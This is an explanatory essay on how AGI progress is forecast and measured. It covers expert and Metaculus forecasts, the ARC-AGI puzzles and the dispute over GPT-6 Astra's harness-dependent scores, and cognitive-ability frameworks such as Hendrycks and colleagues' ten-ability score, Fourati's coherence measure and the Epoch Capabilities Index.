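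Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the surveys. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AGI counts as existing once most panelists agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

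The condition makes 2050 look earlier than it is. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, comes to about a 40% chance by 2050. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions do not multiply exactly.)

Letting a panel decide the outcome can also make forecasts hard to interpret. For another question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario but changed the wording after readers objected, according to a note to *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of panelists is different from a probability, because an expert who is sure that rapid progress will not happen could still answer 23% if she expects about a quarter of the panelists to think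 that it has.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two AGI questions that depend on lists of tests. For "weakly general AI", one system has to:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
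- learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

The strong version of the question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. In late July 2026, the median dates on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the strong version.

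Metaculus has the clearest rules, but its targets are furthest from automating all work. A system could pass every test on both lists and still be unable to run a payroll department or fix a roof. The institute's panel has a target much closer to paid work, but it leaves out mainly physical jobs, and the verdict will depend on what panelists believe. AI Impacts covers every occupation but provides no way to tell when machines have reached the target.

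### How much of the disagreement is about the target

In the 2024 survey, asking about every occupation instead of every task changed the forecast date by 56 years, while eight years of AI progress changed the date for every task by only 19 years. On the institute's panel, experts and superforecasters using the same definition differed by three years. These comparisons suggest that people who quote AGI dates decades apart may well have different targets in mind, although question order and curve fitting account for an unknown part of the 56 years.

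Under a very loose definition, AGI may already exist. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed. Cybernews defined it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The percentage is unreliable because it represents only 23 people in a small online poll. Someone could agree with them and still not expect full automation until 2098.

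But the target does not fully explain the dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a much less demanding target than AI Impacts used. Machines had to do just over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers surveyed gave 2060 as the 50% date, almost the same as the 2061 and 2059 that AI Impacts got for every task in 2016 and 2022. Respondents may have answered from a general feeling about human-level AI and paid little attention to the percentages. The target also does not explain why the institute's panel, whose question excluded jobs that are mainly physical, gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents gave for every task.

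People also disagree about targets that leave little room for interpretation, because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. In 2025 the institute asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave it a chance of 81% or more and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

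### How forecasts of test scores turned out

It is too early to check a forecast for 2042, but benchmark forecasts can be checked within a year or two. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach by June 2022. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecasters expected 12.7%, and the best model scored 50.3%. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. They overestimated progress on another benchmark, which measures whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

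In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

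This record is a reason to expect the dates for well-defined tests to be too late. It is a much weaker reason to expect a date earlier than 2098, because the forecasters underestimated how quickly models would learn to solve problems that someone had already written down and could mark. A date for automating every occupation also depends on how much of people's work consists of such problems.

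## The ARC-AGI puzzles

MATH and MMLU, the exams on which forecasters underestimated AI, test skill at kinds of problems that developers know about in advance. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that such skill is weak evidence of intelligence. He made a set of puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns to do something new. The puzzles are now in their third version, ARC-AGI-3, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests. The puzzles are relevant to full automation because no fixed list of tasks can cover jobs that don't exist yet.

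### Why skill is a poor measure

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) uses chess to warn against judging a machine's general ability by its skill at one task. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning. By the time IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess program but very little about thinking. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because people have to learn the game, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same level without learning the way people do.

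Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing their own knowledge of the task into the system or by training it on so much data that every new situation resembles an old one. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores a good response for each of an enormous number of situations and returns the one for the nearest match. With unlimited data, it could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

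Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at previously unknown tasks. If two systems reach the same skill after the same practice, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent. The tasks must also require the system to adapt, and he proposes a measure of how much:

generalization difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

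Here S is the shortest program that does well enough on the final test, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. H(S) is the length of S, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that can turn T into S. The ratio is 0 if T passes the test and close to 1 if T is almost no help. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for realistic tasks, and Chollet says the lack of any such figure for his own puzzles is a weakness.

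*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

### One puzzle from the first version

Chollet called his 1,000 puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, and kept 200 of them private. Each puzzle has about three demonstrations, each a pair of grids of coloured squares in which an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to build the output grid, choosing its height, width and the colour of every square. A single wrong square makes the answer wrong, and the solver has three attempts.

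In one of Chollet's examples, the rule is to continue a diagonal line that rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. A person might solve it as follows:

1. Compare each input with its output and notice that the line has grown.
2. Notice that it keeps its direction until it reaches something red and then bounces off.
3. Check this rule against every demonstration and reject rivals, such as "the line stops at red".
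4. Draw the line on the new grid, square by square, through each bounce.

The puzzles require no language or facts about the world. They rely on ideas that Chollet takes to be innate in people, such as objects, contact, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising other puzzles should not help much with a new one.

### What the later versions changed

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complex. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

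ARC-AGI-3 replaced the pairs of grids with 135 small games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned on earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go".

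Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models. This carries a small risk of leaks because the models run on their developers' computers. It keeps another 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help only to a limited extent.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by paying 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that the average person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published gameplay logs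 that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes to finish a level. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed that level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. People who gave up do not affect this baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the formula is:

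level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio is squared, blind trial and error earns almost no credit. (The paper gives the maximum score for a level as 115%, but its formula yields 132%.) Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also notes, so an AI can compute for an hour before a move without lowering its score.

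Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An AI that completes only the first four levels, as efficiently as the human baseline, gets 10/15, or 67%. If it takes twice as many actions, it gets 17%. ARC Prize stops a run once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because full runs can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

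These rules changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and that an AI earned nothing extra for beating it. The April paper uses the middle player as the baseline and allows a small bonus for beating it, which makes the standard easier to meet.

### The course of the scores

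ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used a program that searched through combinations of simple hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 kept training its model on the demonstrations of each puzzle during the test. That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a test of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

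ARC Prize ran or verified the 2026 results in this table, and the older ones come from competitions with private test sets.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner (NVIDIA's NVARC team) | 24% |
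| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (April scoring) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose abruptly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, hardly different from the launch scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record.

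Accuracy alone doesn't show how much systems differ in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on all three versions of ARC-AGI, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

### Astra's two scores on one day

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both of Astra's scores, which come from the same semi-private games. The tests differed in how much of its own earlier work the model could use.

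On the Standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after every move and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning available, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which means summarising a conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, and that the harness deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

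Astra's two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings, but this does not explain the gap. At "max" effort, Astra scored 62.7% on Standard and 98.6% on the adapter. At "high" effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than its best result on Standard. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

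An odd result on the Standard harness supports OpenAI's complaint. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize wants the Standard score to show how models compare when they all use the same minimal interface. The adapter score shows how well Astra does with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it and sells. The 62.7% score is therefore the right one for comparing Astra with Opus 5, and 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer's copy of Astra could do with these games. The most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but both the model and the harness had changed between those scores. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had made this mistake. On the Standard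 harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The adapter differs from the harnesses that ARC Prize warned about at launch. Researchers at Duke University built one such harness around Claude Opus 4.6 with a few public games in mind. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that all customers can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. Retained reasoning and compaction meet that condition. The Standard harness is also hard to call neutral, because deleting a model's reasoning is a design choice too and may hurt some models more than others.

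OpenAI and ARC Prize had different reasons for publishing the result. OpenAI was launching a product. Its announcement quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The quotation does not mention that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize compares companies, so it gave both scores and labelled the harnesses. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. It called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not endorse the claim that Astra is AGI.

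### Learning, practice or a better harness

Better harnesses explain part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, as the jump in GPT-5.6 Sol's score shows. But they cannot explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on Standard, which must come from changes in the models. It is hard to tell whether the models improved through general learning or through practice on similar puzzles.

General learning was probably important in solving ARC-AGI-1. Between 2019 and 2024 developers made language models far larger, but the models' scores on these puzzles barely rose. Scores rose when models began to reason before answering, and ARC Prize found that in March 2026 the latest models without this ability still did poorly.

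There is also good evidence that models have practised on puzzles like these. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview, the version tested in December 2024, on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. A developer can go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. ARC Prize believes that leading models had such dense practice for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally". It once gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model's training included ARC data, but not how much that raised its score.

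Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how well a tiny model can do on ARC puzzles after training only on ARC data. The model has 75 million parameters, and training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. By Cognizant's own count, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

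The evidence is mixed on whether Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from better reasoning. ARC Prize attributes the model's score to better reasoning. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, although nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Witness is only one private test, but its results are consistent with part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain coming from practice.

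ARC Prize's replays of Astra are evidence of general learning. In each unfamiliar game, Astra worked out the rules, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. On the adapter at max effort, it took 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But Chollet's definition counts all the experience a system needed to acquire a skill, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. If Astra had practised on a million similar games during training, that practice would not have lowered its score. The human players had never seen the games, though they had a lifetime of other experience.

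### From puzzles to paid work

Chollet expected success on his puzzles to transfer to work. He thought a machine that solved them at human level could learn a new task from a handful of demonstrations, and could therefore do a wide range of things that normally require human intelligence. As evidence, he cited the fact that people's scores on similar IQ tests predict how well they do at other mental tasks. He called these claims "highly speculative".

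This is close to the inference that Chollet rejected for chess. A person's test score may predict how well they do other things because people use the same abilities for both, but a machine may solve the puzzles in some other way. Cognizant's model, for example, solves three quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles but would be no use in any occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, warns that a benchmark like this may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. A model may also produce the right grid without having acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems, a possibility that *PotARCin* (2026) raises.

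Low scores can also mislead, by badly understating how useful a model is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI says the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

ARC Prize argues that progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 signalled the arrival of useful coding agents from late 2024 to late 2025. The timing fits, but this is one episode in one field, and programming suits AI particularly well because a computer can check the results. ARC Prize writes that reasoning models can automate work only where they have enough knowledge of the field and a way to verify answers. Chollet set a higher standard for benchmarks, which was that researchers should measure how closely success on the test tracks success at a range of real tasks. He listed the absence of such a study among ARC's weaknesses.

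The games also leave out much of what makes work difficult. They wait for the player to move, their rules never change, and each level has a definite way to win. A nurse or a site manager has to act while the situation changes, often with several people who want different things. ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

Full automation requires machines to be cheaper than people as well as better, and Astra is not yet cheaper even at these games. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. They did not complete every game, so the human cost per solved game was higher than the roughly $17.78 these payments add up to.

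### Replacing each solved test

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Each version of the puzzles tests only a small part of that ability, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It describes the series as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves.

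An obvious complaint is that the designers keep changing the standard AI has to meet. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Because the designers look for tasks that current models fail, each new version starts with very low scores, which are weak evidence of how far AI is from human ability in general.

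The ARC-AGI series can be informative even if no single test is decisive. Each new version targets a weakness that its predecessor did not test, so a model that does well on all three has shown that it can infer a rule, combine several rules and explore an unfamiliar game. The designers have to keep finding tasks that untrained people can do in minutes and the best models cannot. If a serious search eventually finds none, that will be better evidence of general ability than a perfect score on any one version.

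The search seems to be getting harder. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, but AI scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 within 16 months of its release. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games that both could solve. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

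The shorter lifespans could also reflect AI companies' current spending and their focus on well-known tests. All three versions consist of coloured grids, so a longer series of the same kind would still provide no evidence about physical work.

ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Such a test might be closer to some highly skilled jobs, but it would need a different human baseline, because most people can't do either task in a 20-minute session at a test centre.

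## Scoring models on a battery of human cognitive abilities

The ARC-AGI puzzles mainly test one skill, working out an unfamiliar rule. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats this skill as part of one of ten abilities. The others include memory, vision and mathematics. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores models from 0% to 100% on tests adapted from those psychologists give people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

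Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His 32 co-authors include Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Turing Trap*; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of intelligence behind the tests.

### The theory behind the ten abilities

That theory, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), comes from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who can repeat a list of digits backwards are usually also good at rearranging a list of letters, one ability, such as working memory, may explain both results.

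CHC has three levels. The bottom level consists of more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which psychologists infer because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to its critics. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow CHC to some extent.

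One standard list of human cognition has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement. They merged two kinds of knowledge and split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving what one already knows. This left ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

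### How the tests work

The table gives an example of what each ability requires, along with the points (out of 10) that the two models earned.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in exams that US school students take for college credit | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document several pages long | 6 | 10 |
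| Mathematics | Solve over 90% of the algebra problems in MATH | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
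| Visual processing | Read clocks and rotate shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech and decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal and move a mouse pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

Most points depend on pass marks, so a score can jump when a model improves slightly, or stay the same while it improves a lot. For pattern puzzles, the testers compare a model with a human population. It gets no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th to the 90th, and two points above that. They give the puzzles once as images and once in words, so a model can earn up to four points.

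Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks but do not supply a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it easier to replace a contaminated or saturated benchmark, but two graders can give the same model different scores. A score of 100% is a higher standard than the definition suggests, because it represents mastery of every area tested, including competition algebra and university calculus. Many well-educated adults would fall short of that, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it has 57% of a typical graduate's ability.

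The paper excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is close to full automation of labour, but they do not try to measure it.

The project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, so its latest total was for a model released a year earlier. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 would not change the total much by itself, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate that benchmark's games to a test of adaptation worth one point in 100. Even full marks for on-the-spot reasoning would raise GPT-5 only from 57% to 60%.

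### The zero for long-term memory

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. In one of these tests, the model reads a new 3,000-word short story. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session, disables external tools and asks about the plot. Without a new session, the model could reread the story in its context window, the text it can process at one time. A person who had read the story two days ago would probably remember the main events, but GPT-5 started each session with no memory of it.

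Developers can work around this by putting a company's entire codebase in the context window, or by having the model search a collection of documents before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use one strength to hide a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

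An employer may not care whether an assistant remembers a client's address or looks it up. If notes and searches work well enough, a score of zero for memory exaggerates how much this limits a model's usefulness. But much of what an employee learns on the job is never written down, such as which supplier is always late or why the last attempt to change a process failed. A model would have to notice that these things matter and record them before it could look them up, and a test that bans notes doesn't measure how well it would do that.

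### How the method of combining scores decides the answer

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which gives the same result as taking their arithmetic mean. Suppose a model scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, is 0% because one zero makes the product zero. The same model therefore looks almost finished or completely inadequate depending on the choice of mean.

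Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets a model's strengths make up for a missing ability. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is:

AGIₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At 0, where the formula itself breaks down, Fourati uses the geometric mean. At −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. He does not choose one value of *p*, but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

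coherence-based score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGIₚ d*p*

GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. For GPT-5, Fourati reports 58% at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and 0% at −0.5 and −1. (His 58% is one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues give.) The 16% is misleading, because GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero. The whole 16% comes from Fourati replacing each zero with a tiny positive number to make the calculation work. This replacement affects the final score much less, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% with a true zero.

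The same method gives about 36% to the imaginary model with nine perfect abilities and one missing. Any model that scores zero on an ability stays below 50% overall, because half the range of *p* contributes nothing. Fourati also simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. On the scores in the table, this change raises the arithmetic mean by only three points, to 60%, but raises the coherence-based score from 24% to about 54%. GPT-5's weakness in memory storage therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two measures.

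How researchers divide up the abilities can affect a model's score as much as the formula does. In the older list of 16, storage and retrieval are one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have got 2 out of 10 for long-term memory. Its arithmetic mean over nine abilities would have been 61%, and its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to 54%. They had a reason to separate the two, since later versions of CHC also do so. But a model's apparent distance from AGI should not depend this heavily on whether psychologists count storage and retrieval as one ability or two.

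Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 18% in its Pro version and about 10% in another setting, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. His 7% for GPT-4 is close to the model's score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but that does not show that all its abilities, including long-term memory, are nearly at human level.

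His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. A model that forgets every conversation cannot manage a long project, however good it is at mathematics. The same model might translate short documents very well. For that job, the arithmetic mean could be too harsh, because poor musical judgement also lowers the score. Which abilities can make up for others depends on the job. Full automation includes every job, so every ability that some job requires would eventually have to be good enough.

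Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They warn that a model with a 90% total and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. The separate scores show an unevenness that any single number would hide. Current models are very good at some tasks and very poor at others that people find no harder.

### Google DeepMind's levels and its cognitive framework

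In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels to use in place of a single AGI threshold. They rate a system's performance separately from its generality, which can be narrow or general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe the levels above the lowest in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

- "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks.
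- "Expert" systems reach the 90th percentile.
- "Virtuoso" systems reach the 99th percentile.
- "Superhuman" systems do better than all people.

Morris and colleagues class AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, as a virtuoso system with narrow ability. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". They grade autonomy separately, so a system can reach a high level without acting by itself.

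This scheme avoids averaging, but the word "most" causes the same difficulty here as in OpenAI's Charter. A model with no long-term memory could be competent at most tasks if the chosen list included few that required it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further, and that there is no formal procedure for changing the levels or the benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the division into narrow and general. They proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

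In March 2026 Google DeepMind presented a second approach, much closer to the ten-ability test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would test AI systems on tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of people, and see where each system falls in the range of human scores.

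Testing a sample of people would correct a weakness in the pass marks that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because it would show how many people reach a given standard. But the framework still needs tests. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they also launched a competition on the data-science site Kaggle for outsiders to build them. Google DeepMind's list of ten abilities has a separate category for social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten divides social skills among knowledge, vision and reasoning. Giving each item equal weight would therefore value social ability quite differently under the two schemes.

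### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index infers one score for each model from its results on many existing benchmarks, rather than starting from a list of human abilities. The statistical method resembles one that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that each model has one level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a rate at which scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI then finds the values that best fit the known scores. This lets it compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks, and keep using the scale after a benchmark becomes saturated.

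On this scale, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 (range 120.8 to 130.1) and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5 (range 159.3 to 165.8), which is a large improvement. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, is less than a point behind Claude Fable 5, and their ranges overlap almost completely, so the index does not reliably show which of the two is better.

The index has no natural endpoint, so a score of 162.5 doesn't measure how close a model is to a person, whereas 100% on the ten-ability test represents a described level of human ability. The index also leaves out any ability that none of its benchmarks test. If no benchmark required a model to remember something from last week, a model with perfect memory could get the same score as a model with none. A highly ranked model can also do poor work, as Epoch AI found when it tried top-ranked models on its own staff's office tasks.

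### Whether the tests mean the same for machines

People who do well on pattern puzzles tend to do well on other mental tests too. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally because, they write, this correlation does not necessarily hold for AI. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person.

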